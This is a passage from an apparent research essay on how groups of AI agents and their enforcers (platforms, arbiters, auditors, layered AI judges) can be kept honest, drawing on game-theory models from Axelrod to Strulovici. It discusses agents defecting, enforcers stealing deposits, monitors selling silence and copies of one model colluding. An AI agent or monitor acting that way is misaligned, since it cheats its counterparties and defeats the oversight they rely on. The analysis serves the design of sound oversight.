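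No member stands at the top of the chain, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards, but the rule is open to secret agreements, like the platforms' arrangement. Suppose A has defected, B must punish it, and δ is 0.8. If B spares A, B saves 1 unit and expects to lose 2.4 in the next round, so it wants a bribe of more than 1.4. A would pay up to 3 to escape punishment. A bribe of 2 suits both, as long as the group forgets A's offence once B's turn has passed. If A instead remains due for punishment until somebody carries it out, the bribe only delays the punishment by one round. That delay is worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 to A, which is less than B needs, so no deal is possible. Even this rule would not prevent a deal that also included the members whose turns came later.

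### Who pays for punishing

The example assigned each punishment to a particular member. In a looser group, where anyone may punish, each member would rather leave punishing to others, because it makes the punisher worse off. A member that keeps the rule but leaves punishing violators to others is a second-order free rider. Such members do better than punishers, and if others imitate the more successful members, punishers disappear and defectors go unpunished.

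Robert Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, used a computer simulation to study how a norm against defecting might be enforced. Players differed in how readily they defected and how readily they punished defectors they saw, and the more successful strategies spread in each generation. Punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff, and the norm did not reliably take hold. It did take hold when he added a metanorm, which allowed players to punish those who had seen a defection and not punished it.

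Two levels of punishment were enough in Axelrod's model, although the regress seems to require infinitely many. This is partly because a single trait, vengefulness, governed both the punishment of defectors and the punishment of those who spared them. The model therefore could not produce third-order free riders, who punish defectors but not those who spare them. Researchers who later replicated and extended the model confirmed that two levels suffice under some conditions. They also found that metanorms fail when the population contains two groups of unequal power, unless the players use a more elaborate system of sanctions.

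Another solution is for members to pay for punishment in advance. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) compares this with members punishing one another individually. When punishment is individual and everyone contributes to the common good, nobody can tell which members would punish. When members pay into a punishment fund beforehand, the group can immediately see who hasn't paid and fine them.

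Perc simulated a population on a square grid. Punishers contributed to a common good and paid 1 unit into the punishment fund. Cooperators contributed to the common good but not to the fund, which made them second-order free riders. Defectors contributed to neither. Each group multiplied its contributions by a factor r and shared the result equally among all its members. Defectors paid a full fine, and cooperators paid a fraction of it. Without punishment, cooperators survived only when r was above 3.74.

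Punishers survived only if second-order free riders paid more in fines than the 1 unit that punishers paid into the fund. The fine therefore had to exceed 1 when cooperators paid all of it, and 2 when they paid half. The outcome changed abruptly at the threshold. In one pair of runs with the half fine and r = 4, cooperators replaced every punisher at a fine of 1.99, and punishers replaced every cooperator at 2.01.

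Once the cooperators were gone, the fund could sustain itself under suitable conditions, even when half the population defected. Perc concluded that second-order free riders endanger punishment more than defectors do. He attributed the abruptness to the simplifying assumption that punishment is unconditional, and acknowledged that punishers and second-order free riders can coexist in real life.

The simplification that matters more for the regress is that the simulated fund automatically collects fines from everyone who owes them, wherever they are on the grid. In a real group, someone has to decide who owes a fine and collect the money, and that person could keep it. Perc's result shows how a group can get its members to pay for an enforcer, but it assumes the enforcer is honest.

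### Audits without a known end

In *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, Levine and Modica (2016) let the group's members do the enforcing. They answer Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians by saying that the guardians must guard each other, which is possible only if the game has no definite ending.

A group of at least three members does something together once, such as lobbying a government. Rounds of auditing follow, in which the members form a circle and each chooses whether to audit its neighbour. In the first round, an auditor checks whether the neighbour did what the group had agreed. In every later round, it checks whether the neighbour did its own audit in the previous round. An auditor sees only a good or a bad signal, which is sometimes wrong, and a bad signal leads to punishment. After each round, the auditing continues with a probability that the group chose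 at the start.

The group wants that probability to be as low as possible, because audits and punishments leave members worse off, but high enough that no member gains by skipping an audit. In an invented example, a member gains 1 unit by breaking the agreement, loses 4 when punished, and loses 0.4 when it carries out an audit. An honest member produces a bad signal one time in ten, and a member that broke the agreement or skipped an audit does so six times in ten.

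Breaking the agreement brings a gain of 1 but raises the chance of a bad signal in an audit by 0.5, and a bad signal leads to a loss of 4. If the first audit takes place with probability 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which cancels the gain. Skipping an audit saves 0.4 and raises the chance of a bad signal in the next round by 0.5, so that round must take place with probability 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. The group holds about 0.6 audit rounds on average. Another round can always follow, but the chain of audits is usually very short.

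Each member loses 0.5 units to the scheme in this case, according to Levine and Modica's formula. Members bear this loss even if nobody ever cheats, because they still spend resources on audits and sometimes punish honest members after a false signal. If the agreement is worth 1 unit to each member, it is still worth having.

They prove that such a scheme works only if the punishment is large enough to outweigh the temptation and the cost of auditing is low relative to how much a bad signal reveals. In the example, the scheme would be impossible if an audit cost more than 2 units, because no probability of another round would make auditing worthwhile. Where the scheme is possible and the common good is valuable enough, groups of any size contribute fully. Without the scheme, only small groups contribute. The model assumes that members keep to the agreed probabilities. A member who expects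 an unfavourable audit would prefer the rounds to stop, so that member must not be able to influence whoever or whatever decides whether another round takes place.

### Evidence from people and the problem of starting

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested a hypothesis drawn from Hobbes's remark about covenants and the sword. It noted that political theorists often assume that people who are strongly tempted to break their word cannot make credible commitments unless an external agent enforces them. In its laboratory experiments, groups drew on a shared resource that they could exhaust, as a fishing community can. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, some could pay to fine one another but not talk, and others could talk once and then impose fines.

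Fines without talk did little good, since the groups spent much of the gain on the fines. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines did very well. Nobody outside the groups enforced anything beyond the rules of the experiment.

In later experiments, communication helped groups more than penalties did. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a study, with Ostrom among the researchers, in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a common stock. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which the private benefits and costs of contributing were nonlinear, which is more realistic than earlier designs. Peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not participants could make agreements, while non-binding agreements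 helped considerably.

The folk theorem's weak point is that it allows many equilibria. Talk can help a group settle on a good one, which fines alone cannot do. But people may also keep promises for reasons outside the theory. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the article based on her Nobel lecture, Ostrom says that "cheap talk" in experiments raised joint payoffs, contrary to what game theory predicted. AI agents may not share whatever made the participants honest, so these experiments are stronger evidence for self-enforcement among people than among machines.

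A group also has to get from no enforcement to some. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, modelled 20 agents who can defect, contribute to a common resource, or contribute and also monitor the rest for a share of the resource. Monitors punish defectors, but each can make only a few checks. By their formulas, even at the settings that favour an institution, a lone contributor who also monitors gives up 1 unit to contribute and 0.5 to monitor, and gets back about 0.24. Each defector expects to lose only 0.25 in punishment, much less than the 1 unit it would give up by contributing. Four monitors raise that expected loss to 1 and make contributing worthwhile.

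Universal defection is therefore stable even when an established institution would serve everyone better. Anagnou and colleagues found that fewer cooperators were needed to get the institution going when agents misjudged the risk of punishment in different ways, even though their errors averaged out across the group. Designers of AI agents could instead start a population with enough monitors, but the designers would then be acting as an enforcer, at least at first.

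### Reputation among changing partners

Agents on the internet may never meet the same partner twice, but an agent that cheats can still suffer for it if its next partner knows. According to Tewolde and colleagues, reputation can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if players can see enough of their partners' past dealings, or a summary of them, and are likely to play again, whether or not with the same partner.

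How much agents can see of each other's history affects whether they will punish defection. Suppose agents change partners every round and see only whether the new partner cooperated or defected last time. Their rule is to cooperate with a partner that cooperated and defect against one that defected. B now meets D, which defected last time and is cooperating this time to repair its record. Under the rule, B should defect, which earns it 3 instead of 2. But B's next partner will see that defection and defect in turn, so B will earn 0 instead of 2 in the next round. If B weights that round's payoff by δ, punishing D gains 1 and loses 2δ, so B punishes only if δ is at most 1/2.

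The calculation would be the same if D had a clean record, because the record does not distinguish a justified defection from an unprovoked one. Defecting against an innocent partner also gains 1 and loses 2δ, so the rule deters it only if δ is at least 1/2. So unless δ is exactly 1/2, either nobody has reason to punish or everybody has reason to cheat. B does best to be a second-order free rider that cooperates with everyone.

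To fix the rule, agents need to know about their partner's past partners. Each agent then has a good or bad standing, which defection damages only if the partner's standing was good. B can defect against D and earn 3 without damaging its own standing. D earns 0 in the round when it accepts punishment, then returns to good standing. If D defected again, it would earn 1 now but face the same punishment one round later, so accepting the punishment is at least as good when 2δ is at least 1. Every part of the rule now holds if δ is at least 1/2.

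But B's judgment of D depends on whether D's earlier victim was itself in good standing, which depends on that victim's dealings, and so on back through the records. Here the regress is in the information B needs. If someone updates a label showing each agent's standing after every round, agents need only the latest label, but whoever updates the labels can sell good ones. If agents instead rely on gossip or reviews, a cheat can claim that its victim deserved it.

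Game theorists disagree about whether a reputation system needs information beyond each partner's own past actions. Tewolde and colleagues note that people seem to judge partners mostly by those actions, although in theory the additional information helps eliminate second-order free riders.

### Where AI agents may not meet the conditions

All of these arrangements require each party to see what the others did. If B notices A's defection only with probability q, grim trigger requires δ to be at least 1/(1 + q). That is 2/3 when B notices half of all defections, and about 0.91 when B notices one in ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, B can infer a defection from its own payoff, but an agent that has bought a research summary may never learn that the seller skipped half of the sources.

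*Governing AI Agents* argues that monitoring will probably be hard. AI agents may work at a speed and scale that make human supervision very costly, and some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are difficult to evaluate even afterwards. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways. False alarms are also a risk. Levine and Modica point out that if any apparent violation ends cooperation for everyone, a little noise in a large group will end it quickly, which is a reason to punish individuals instead.

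A group can punish individual agents only if they remain identifiable. An agent that can change its name after cheating escapes the punishment attached to the old name. The group can remove the advantage of changing names by giving all newcomers a bad standing. Under the standing rule above, a renamed cheater would then earn 0 in its first round, as it would have under its old name, but so would an honest newcomer.

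An owner can run many copies of one agent, and *Governing AI Agents* notes that some agents can create others to carry out parts of a task. If a copy or subagent cheats, the group has to decide whether the bad standing belongs to that instance, to every copy, or to the owner. Only the owner's identity is hard to replace, but giving the owner the bad standing requires some way to prove who the owner is.

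The parties also must not know which round will be the last. If A and B know that they will play exactly five rounds, neither has anything to lose in the fifth, so both defect in it. Since nothing they do in the fourth round can change that, they defect in the fourth as well, and so on back to the first. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, explains that this argument fails when there is no last period to start from. AI agents may often have one, for example because an agent knows that its task ends on Friday or that its developer will retire the model next month. Cooperation can fail in the same way even when the end is uncertain. If both agents know that δ will fall below 1/2 at some point and stay there, they will defect from that point on, and therefore in every earlier round too. A deposit that a party forfeits for cheating in the last round can fix this, but someone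 has to hold the deposit.

Threats can also fail because the parties can renegotiate. After one defection under grim trigger, A and B earn 1 each in every later round, when they could earn 2 each by agreeing to ignore the defection and cooperate again. If A expects B to agree to this, the threat does not deter A. Agents that can exchange messages with almost no effort may find it particularly easy to propose such a deal.

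The remedy is a punishment that the punisher prefers to forgiveness. Suppose that after A defects, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both cooperate again. B earns 3 in that round instead of 2, so it has no reason to call the punishment off. A gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 in the next round, a loss worth 2δ now, so it has no reason to defect if δ is at least 1/2. Under the same condition, A does better to accept its punishment than to postpone it. The rule therefore has the same threshold as grim trigger, and it survives renegotiation. Levine and Modica also extend their model of auditing to allow for renegotiation.

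Finally, the party must have something to lose. *Governing AI Agents* extends its doubts about fines and imprisonment to reputational damage, which deters only agents that consider it. It also argues that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence rather than bad motives. An agent that misinforms a customer about a refund policy because it has never encountered such a question isn't weighing gains against losses, and a threat cannot improve its answer.

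Unlike a fine, a refusal to cooperate can set back an agent that does not value money, as long as the agent needs others' help to reach its goal. An agent that has to book a flight, for example, fails if no airline's agent will deal with it. The threat of refusal deters an agent only if the agent anticipates it and plans accordingly, and an agent that exists only for one booking has little reason to care about refusals that later agents will face.

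The agent's developer does have a reason to care about future dealings. A note in *Governing AI Agents* cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's view that companies producing AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputation, and they could train their agents accordingly. The δ that matters would then be the chance that the company deals again, which is much higher than the chance that one short-lived agent does. This works only if the company can shape what its agent does when no one is watching.

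Even if an agent meets all these conditions, the gain from defecting may be too large for repeated dealing to prevent it. If an agent gains g units at once by defecting and loses 1 unit in each later round, cooperation requires δ to be at least g/(1 + g). That minimum is 0.9 for a gain of 9 units and 0.99 for a gain of 99. At 0.99, the parties must expect to play a hundred rounds on average. No value of δ would keep an agent cooperating if it could take enough in one move to no longer need partners.

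## An enforcer disciplined by those it serves

Two agents that will never meet again can't hold each other to an agreement by threatening to stop dealing. But the enforcer between them, such as an arbiter or a platform, often has future business to lose, because it may serve thousands of other agents after them. This suggests a division of labour in which the enforcer punishes parties that break agreements, and the parties punish a failing enforcer by withdrawing the cooperation it depends on.

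### Producers and an enforcer

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, model this arrangement mathematically. A group of k producers and one enforcer interact over many rounds, each with two stages. In the first stage, each producer chooses how much to cooperate. Cooperating at level x costs the producer x and gives everyone else, including the enforcer, a benefit f(x), which grows more and more slowly as x rises. In the second stage, the enforcer sees those choices and decides how severely to punish each producer. Punishing a producer at level y costs the enforcer y and hurts the producer by g(y).

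If there were only one round, no producer would cooperate and the enforcer would not punish, because each would give something up and get nothing back. The enforcer therefore faces the same kind of temptation as the parties, a problem the contract models avoided by assuming an external enforcer.

With many rounds, the group can reach what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a one-time enforcer punishment equilibrium. All producers cooperate at an agreed level. If one falls short, the enforcer punishes it in the same round, and in the next round everyone cooperates as before, including the offender. If the enforcer fails to punish, all cooperation stops for good. Two conditions have to hold:

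- A producer that shirks saves x and suffers g(y), so x can be at most g(y).
- An enforcer that fails to punish saves y and loses what k producers would have given it in every later round, so y can be at most δ/(1 − δ) × k f(x).

More cooperation gives the enforcer more to lose, so it will carry out heavier punishments, which in turn support more cooperation. But as with the outcomes the folk theorem allows, this is only one of several equilibria. In another, nobody expects the enforcer to punish, so nobody cooperates.

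A group also gives up a producer when it appoints an enforcer. Suppose f(x) = √x, each unit the enforcer spends hurts the offender by one unit, and δ = 0.2. Without an enforcer, the producers can do no better than grim trigger.

| Group | Cooperation by each producer | Total gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven producers | 4 | 176 |
| Ten producers and an enforcer | 6.25 | 187.5 |
| Five producers | 0.64 | 12.8 |
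| Four producers and an enforcer | 1 | 12 |

The enforcer raises cooperation in both groups, but losing a producer matters more in the small one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that an enforcer raises the maximum level of cooperation if the group is large enough, the members are patient enough, or punishment is effective enough. Patience matters because the enforcer makes a sacrifice once to punish and gains from cooperation in every later round, whereas a producer under grim trigger makes a sacrifice to cooperate in every round.

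### The limit on what an enforcer can be trusted with

The enforcer's condition limits how large a temptation of any kind it will resist. Suppose the enforcer gains b in each round in which the parties keep cooperating, and loses all of it from the next round on if it misbehaves. With a discount factor of δ, its loss is δb + δ²b + … = δb/(1 − δ). The enforcer will sacrifice up to that amount to punish a violator, or to pass up a theft. With b = 1, the limit is 9 units when δ is 0.9 and 1 unit when δ is 0.5.

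Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model has no theft, but they argue that adding it would change little as long as the parties can see a theft as easily as a failure to punish. That condition matters because, under Myerson's rule for officials, the limit at δ = 0.9 falls from 9 to 4.5 if the parties notice only half of all thefts.

The limit has to apply to the total the enforcer could take at one time, because an enforcer that expects the parties to leave after any theft has no reason to steal only part of what it holds. In the running example, it holds 4 units for A and B, which is safe at δ = 0.9 and unsafe at δ = 0.5. If it held 4 units for each of three pairs and still gained only 1 unit a round in total, it could take 12, and the arrangement would be unsafe even at δ = 0.9.

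A fee raises the limit on what the enforcer can safely hold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest reading the enforcer's share in their model as a tax on what the producers make, which shrinks when cooperation does. In the running example, the contract raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so neither would pay more than 1 unit a round for it. The enforcer can therefore collect at most 2 units a round, which puts the limit at 18 when δ = 0.9 and 2 when δ = 0.5. But deterring defection takes a deposit of more than 1 unit from each agent, so the enforcer has to hold more than 2. At δ = 0.5, then, no fee that A and B would accept makes it safe for the enforcer to hold their deposits.

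Only the part of the fee above the enforcer's own costs gives it a reason to stay honest, since that is what it would lose by cheating. Parties that bargain the fee down to cost, or choose the cheapest of many competing enforcers, end up with one that has little reason to stay honest. Having more customers helps if the enforcer serves a hundred pairs, can rob only one at a time, and would lose the other ninety-nine when they heard of it. But if it holds all their deposits at once, the amount it could steal grows as fast as its fees.

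The parties also have to be willing to leave a dishonest enforcer. If leaving meant ending all cooperation, they would be tempted to renegotiate, as with grim trigger, because they would be hurt too. A replacement enforcer solves this, because the parties can keep cooperating while the dishonest one still loses its income. But a ready supply of replacements also drives fees down.

The arrangement fails once the enforcer can seize more than the limit. A platform that has handled small deposits honestly for years has shown only that they were worth less to it than its future income, which is poor evidence of how it will handle the first very large one. The parties can sometimes stay under the limit by splitting a deal. If the limit is 9 units and a deal needs deposits of 30, they could complete it in four stages with 7.5 units at risk in each. But some deals, such as the sale of a single secret,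 can't be split.

The threat of leaving also fails when the enforcer no longer needs the parties. An operator about to close its marketplace has a δ near 0, and the fees from A and B may be too small to matter to a large company. Nor can the parties punish an enforcer that can force them to keep working. The threat depends on their freedom to stop cooperating, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky's producers always have. Parties that rely on leaving can act only after a theft, while holders of a shared veto can block it beforehand.

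### Why extra punishment can weaken the enforcer

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when an enforcer can punish a violator, it is often a mistake for the community to punish the violator too. In their model, cooperation benefits everyone, so when producers withhold it to hurt the violator, they also hurt the enforcer, even if it has just done its job. The enforcer then expects less from future cooperation, so it will sacrifice less to punish violators.

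In an invented example, the enforcer and the violator each gain 1 unit a round from the others' cooperation, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If only the enforcer punishes, it will spend up to 9 units doing so. If the others also stop cooperating for one round after a violation, the violator loses a further 0.9 units, but the enforcer will spend at most 8.1. Whether this increases the total harm to the violator depends on how much harm each unit of the enforcer's spending does.

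| Harm done by each unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer alone | Enforcer and one round without cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16.2 + 0.9 = 17.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.9 = 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.05 + 0.9 = 4.95 |

Community punishment of ordinary violators weakens deterrence when each unit the enforcer spends does more than one unit of harm, and strengthens deterrence when it does less. This matches the general result that the group should leave punishment entirely to the enforcer if each unit the enforcer spends always does at least one unit of harm. The spending includes the resources and risk involved in investigating and catching the violator. A platform that can easily freeze an account is a very effective enforcer by this measure, while an arbiter that has to trace an anonymous agent across several networks may need the parties' help.

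Punishing each offence only once is also best. An offender that expected further punishment for the same offence would be less willing to cooperate, and its cooperation is part of the enforcer's reward. Exceptions can arise when producers know more than enforcers do. In one constructed example, an enforcer punishes a producer for a third offence without knowing that it is the third or that another producer is about to stop cooperating for good. This raises the sustainable level of cooperation from 493.827 to 493.830.

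Leaving punishment to the enforcer also helps when parties make mistakes. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for everyone. With an enforcer, cooperation ends only if a producer slips and the enforcer then slips too. If each slips once in a hundred rounds, cooperation ends about once in ten thousand rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts of societies with weak states, such as a study of Somalia, in which small offences grew into feuds and even wars between clans.

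Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, people trade partly within a small community and partly on a wider market, where a government catches some of those who cheat and publishes their names. The community then shuns them, so a conviction does more damage than the fine alone and the government can spend less on enforcement. The models differ mainly in that Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer must decide whether punishing is worth its while, whereas Jackson and Xing's government catches cheats with a probability that depends on its budget. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that their results carry over even when producers can shun an offender individually.

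Jackson and Xing also show how a corrupt enforcer can lose the community's help. If the government convicts innocent people, a conviction is weaker evidence that someone cheated, and members gain less from belonging to a community that may shun them for nothing. Past a certain level of corruption, the community ignores convictions altogether, so a small increase in corruption can cause a sudden drop in how well enforcement works.

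Large systems usually have several levels of enforcers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe an extension in which the lowest level punishes producers, each higher level punishes the one below, and only the top level answers to the producers. If a policeman at the lowest level is negligent, cooperation breaks down only if every level above him fails as well. The parties no longer have to react to every minor failure, but the top enforcer is still subject to the limit of δb/(1 − δ). The levels also may not fail independently, as in Hurwicz's agency, where members passed a share of their bribes up to their supervisors.

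### A judge with records and no force

Parties need to trust an enforcer much less if it cannot seize anything. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models such a judge. The model draws on the law merchant, the commercial code of medieval European traders, and on the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for several decades around 1200. A merchant could sell poor goods at a fair and leave before the buyer found out, and a local judge had no power over him once he was home.

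In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a partner's past. The running example's payoffs fit the model if they are measured relative to mutual defection, so that an honest trade brings each side 1, a lone cheat gains 2, and the victim loses 1. With nothing else in place, everyone cheats. The judge adds the following steps.

1. Before trading, each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
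2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can pay C to complain, but only if it made the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal.

Traders deal honestly with partners that have made their enquiry and owe nothing, and cheat or avoid all others. Suppose an enquiry and a complaint cost 0.5 each, and half of any payment is lost on the way, as might happen if a merchant had to sell land to pay. Cheating gains 1 unit, so the damages must cost the cheat at least 1. The victim then receives 0.5, just enough to cover the complaint. The cheat pays if its future trade is worth at least 1 unit. Each trade brings it 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the enquiry, so its future trade is worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ), and the system works if δ is at least 2/3. The same formula limits the enforcer.

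The rule in step 3 deals with second-order free riders. An enquiry exposes cheats to punishment, which helps other traders more than the one who enquires, so each trader would like to leave enquiries to the rest. The judge gives each trader a private reason to enquire by hearing complaints only from those who have done so. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so traders pay for enquiries but never for complaints or damages.

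The analysis so far assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues then let the judge, who earns a small fee on each enquiry, demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report a judgment against it that does not exist. In the equilibrium they describe, the trader refuses and sits out the round, and the judge loses a fee. The trader refuses because paying once would bring the same demand in every later round. A trader that paid even a tiny bribe could at best cheat once, for 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and would earn nothing later. Refusing brings 0 now and 0.5 in each later round, so it is at least as good as paying if δ is at least 3/4, compared with 2/3 when the judge is honest.

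They leave a harder case unsolved. A trader with an unpaid judgment could bribe the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner and refuse to pay again. This is worth up to 1.5 to the trader each time, which the trader would share with the judge. Only the next partner loses, because they see a clean record and cannot tell that the judge was bribed. So even a judge who cannot use force can profit from hiding judgments, and this kind of bribery is harder to deter than extortion because both the trader and the judge gain.

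Historians dispute that the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that those who ran the fairs controlled entry and jailed merchants caught cheating. The model still proves that a record-keeper can be enough under the stated conditions, but the Champagne fairs are weak evidence that a record-keeper was ever enough in practice. Milgrom and colleagues think that states later took over because an enforcer that can seize property spares every trader the cost of enquiries. They add that a full comparison would have to count the risk of state corruption.

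### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Parties can discipline an enforcer only if enough of them act at once, since a large platform loses little if only A leaves. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of a government as the same kind of coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, as it is when citizens would resist violations together. Weingast argues that citizens struggle to coordinate without help because their situations differ.

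An enforcer can use those differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 3 units from A and offers B 1 unit to stay. Leaving costs each agent 1 unit in interrupted business, and the enforcer returns A's money only if both leave. A would lose a unit by leaving alone, and B would lose 2 by leaving, the cost plus the forgone bribe. B has a reason to help only if it may need A later. If the enforcer would take 3 units from B in the next round once A was no longer willing to help, B does at least as well by leaving with A when the discounted loss, 3δ, is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3.

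Even a willing B has to know that a breach has occurred. If the enforcer keeps A's deposit and claims that A delivered late, B may not be able to tell whether this is a theft or a fair ruling. Hadfield and Weingast's model of law without central sanctions is built around this difficulty. A seller deals with two buyers, and neither buyer can predict what the other will count as a broken promise. Deterring the seller takes a boycott by both buyers, though one round is enough. Both buyers therefore follow an institution that announces which acts deserve punishment, and both boycott whenever it finds that the seller has wronged either of them.

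A buyer joins a boycott over another buyer's loss to keep its own protection. If it stayed out, the seller and the other buyer would conclude that the public rules no longer suited it well enough to be worth defending, and they would stop expecting joint boycotts. This works only if the institution's rulings match each buyer's own judgment often enough, and if each buyer thinks the same is probably true of the other. A buyer therefore has to put up with some rulings it dislikes. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, calls commitment "a double-edged sword" because citizens cannot drop the legal system whenever a law is inconvenient.

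The same reasoning applies when the product is enforcement. Customers can discipline an enforcer more easily if the contract lists the enforcer's breaches in terms anyone can check, such as failing to release a deposit within a day of both sides confirming delivery. If the contract lets the enforcer hold funds "where appropriate", customers will have different ideas of when to leave.

Public rules can also coordinate the people an enforcer relies on. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that widely known human rights laws shape what a government's administrators expect of one another when a ruler asks them to violate rights. An official who expects colleagues to refuse has less to fear from refusing. An enforcer that is a single program has no such officials, and if it is many copies of one program, they may all comply with such a request.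 Only its customers can then withhold support. If they are also copies of one model, they may agree on what counts as a breach, but a developer that controlled both them and the enforcer could train them to keep using it.

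## Layers of arbiters that check one another

Customers can leave an enforcer that robs them, but they often cannot tell a theft from a fair ruling. Another arbiter may be able to, because it can read the contract and examine the evidence. Some designers therefore propose stacking AI arbiters. One decides whether agent A kept its agreement with B, another hears appeals, and a third audits the appeals. The parties then depend less on any single arbiter, but something still has to keep the top arbiter honest, and the arbiters must not collude or share the same faults.

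### Recent designs for disputes between agents

A dispute between agents of different organisations can easily reach a deadlock, because each owner can insist that its agent acted correctly. This is one reason *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that contracts specify in advance how disputes are resolved.

*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) describes a protocol through which agents license data and other intellectual property to one another. It allows three ways to handle a dispute. The agents or an outside arbitrator can review the draft and final terms, which the protocol stores on a blockchain. An arbitration service such as UMA, whose token holders vote on disputed facts, can issue a binding decision. If the automated systems cannot resolve a dispute, the parties can go to court.

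In *RAILS* (2026), a design for clearing payments between agents, several verifiers vote on whether the work meets the agreed terms. If they cannot reach the required confidence, a human arbiter joins them, but the human's ruling counts as one more vote. A party can also appeal a provisional settlement within a fixed period. The appeal returns the case to the verifiers, with any new evidence, rather than sending it to a higher arbiter.

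*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) presents a much fuller design. It is a working paper from the NetX Foundation, whose NetX blockchain would host the system. Ruan objects to letting one agent plan, carry out and evaluate its own work, and proposes to separate these powers as a constitution does.

- Agents make the rules. They split a job into tasks, agree on who may do each task and what the penalties are, and turn the result into a smart contract. One agent checks the contract against a charter before it takes effect. If the agents cannot agree, a mediator agent tries to narrow the difference, and then a committee of people decides.
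- Software carries out the rules. The contract calls only the agents and programs it lists, and no agent can renegotiate the plan while it runs.
- People judge the results. The committee, which includes ethicists and legal experts, writes the charter. Human administrators can halt any contract, and penalties fall on the human owner that every agent must have.

Each branch also inspects the other two. Ruan argues that subverting the system would therefore require corrupting all three branches' records. More than sixty specialised bodies support the branches, and several review other reviewers. One audits the agencies that rate agents' reputations, and another checks that penalties follow the published schedule.

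Ruan illustrates the system with an invented case. A bank's compliance agent holds back a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian trading company because of a 2023 press report, and the company's lawyers complain that the report is out of date. A panel of three hears the complaint: a compliance officer at the bank, an examiner appointed by the NetX DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote with digital tokens), and a specialist with authority from Singapore's financial regulator. The panel reads the agent's recorded reasoning and finds that it applied the written rule correctly. It releases the payment and recommends a change to the rule. Three review bodies then examine the proposed change, and one of them checks whether earlier reviewers followed the proper procedure.

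The panel reaches a sensible result, although the bank has a seat on it and the Brazilian company does not. The safeguard on such a panel depends on who appoints it. Inside one organisation, the human committee is the last layer because it can override a contract that every agent has approved. Across organisations, the last layer is the NetX DAO, which can confiscate the deposit of an agent that breaks the shared rules. A member's voting power in the DAO depends on how many tokens it has deposited and for how long. Human owners and investors can acquire votes, and so can the agent businesses that the DAO governs.

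Nothing in the system can overrule a majority of these votes. Large holders have a reason to rule fairly if unfair rulings would lower the value of their tokens, but this reason has the same limit as a fee. Ruan acknowledges that the conditions under which everyone would accept the DAO's rulings still need theoretical work, and leaves empirical tests of the design to later research.

### Collusion along a chain

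Ruan argues that someone would have to corrupt three branches, but this is reassuring only if corrupting one does not make the next easier to corrupt. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied a chain of monitors in which each can make a deal with the one it checks.

In the model, an agent first decides whether to commit an offence. A monitor can then investigate at a cost. If the agent committed one, the investigation finds proof with some probability below 1. The monitor either announces that it found nothing, which ends the game, or accuses the agent, with or without proof. After an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether the first had proof, and may accuse it in turn. This chain can continue without end. For each accusation, the accuser receives a reward and the accused pays a fine. A monitor that discovers real wrongdoing can also accept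 a payment from the wrongdoer to keep quiet.

Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, then in any equilibrium where monitors have no reason to collude, no monitor at any level investigates and truthfully reports what it finds. If no such equilibrium exists, monitors sell their silence about every true discovery, and any public accusation is false.

A wrongdoer would pay a monitor up to the amount of the fine for its wrongdoing to stay silent, so the monitor's reward for an accusation must be at least as large as that fine. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to accuse without investigating. Only the fine for a false accusation deters this, and because the next monitor misses some false accusations, that fine must be larger than the reward. To keep the next monitor from selling its silence, its reward must in turn be at least as large as the fine for a false accusation.

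Suppose A owes a fine of 2 units for defecting, every monitor above the first investigates honestly, and an investigation exposes a false accusation 80% of the time. Each fine must then be at least 1.25 times the reward for the misconduct it is meant to deter.

| Monitor | Smallest reward for an accusation | Smallest fine for accusing without proof |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 3.1 |
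| Third | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Tenth | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Twentieth | 139 | 173 |

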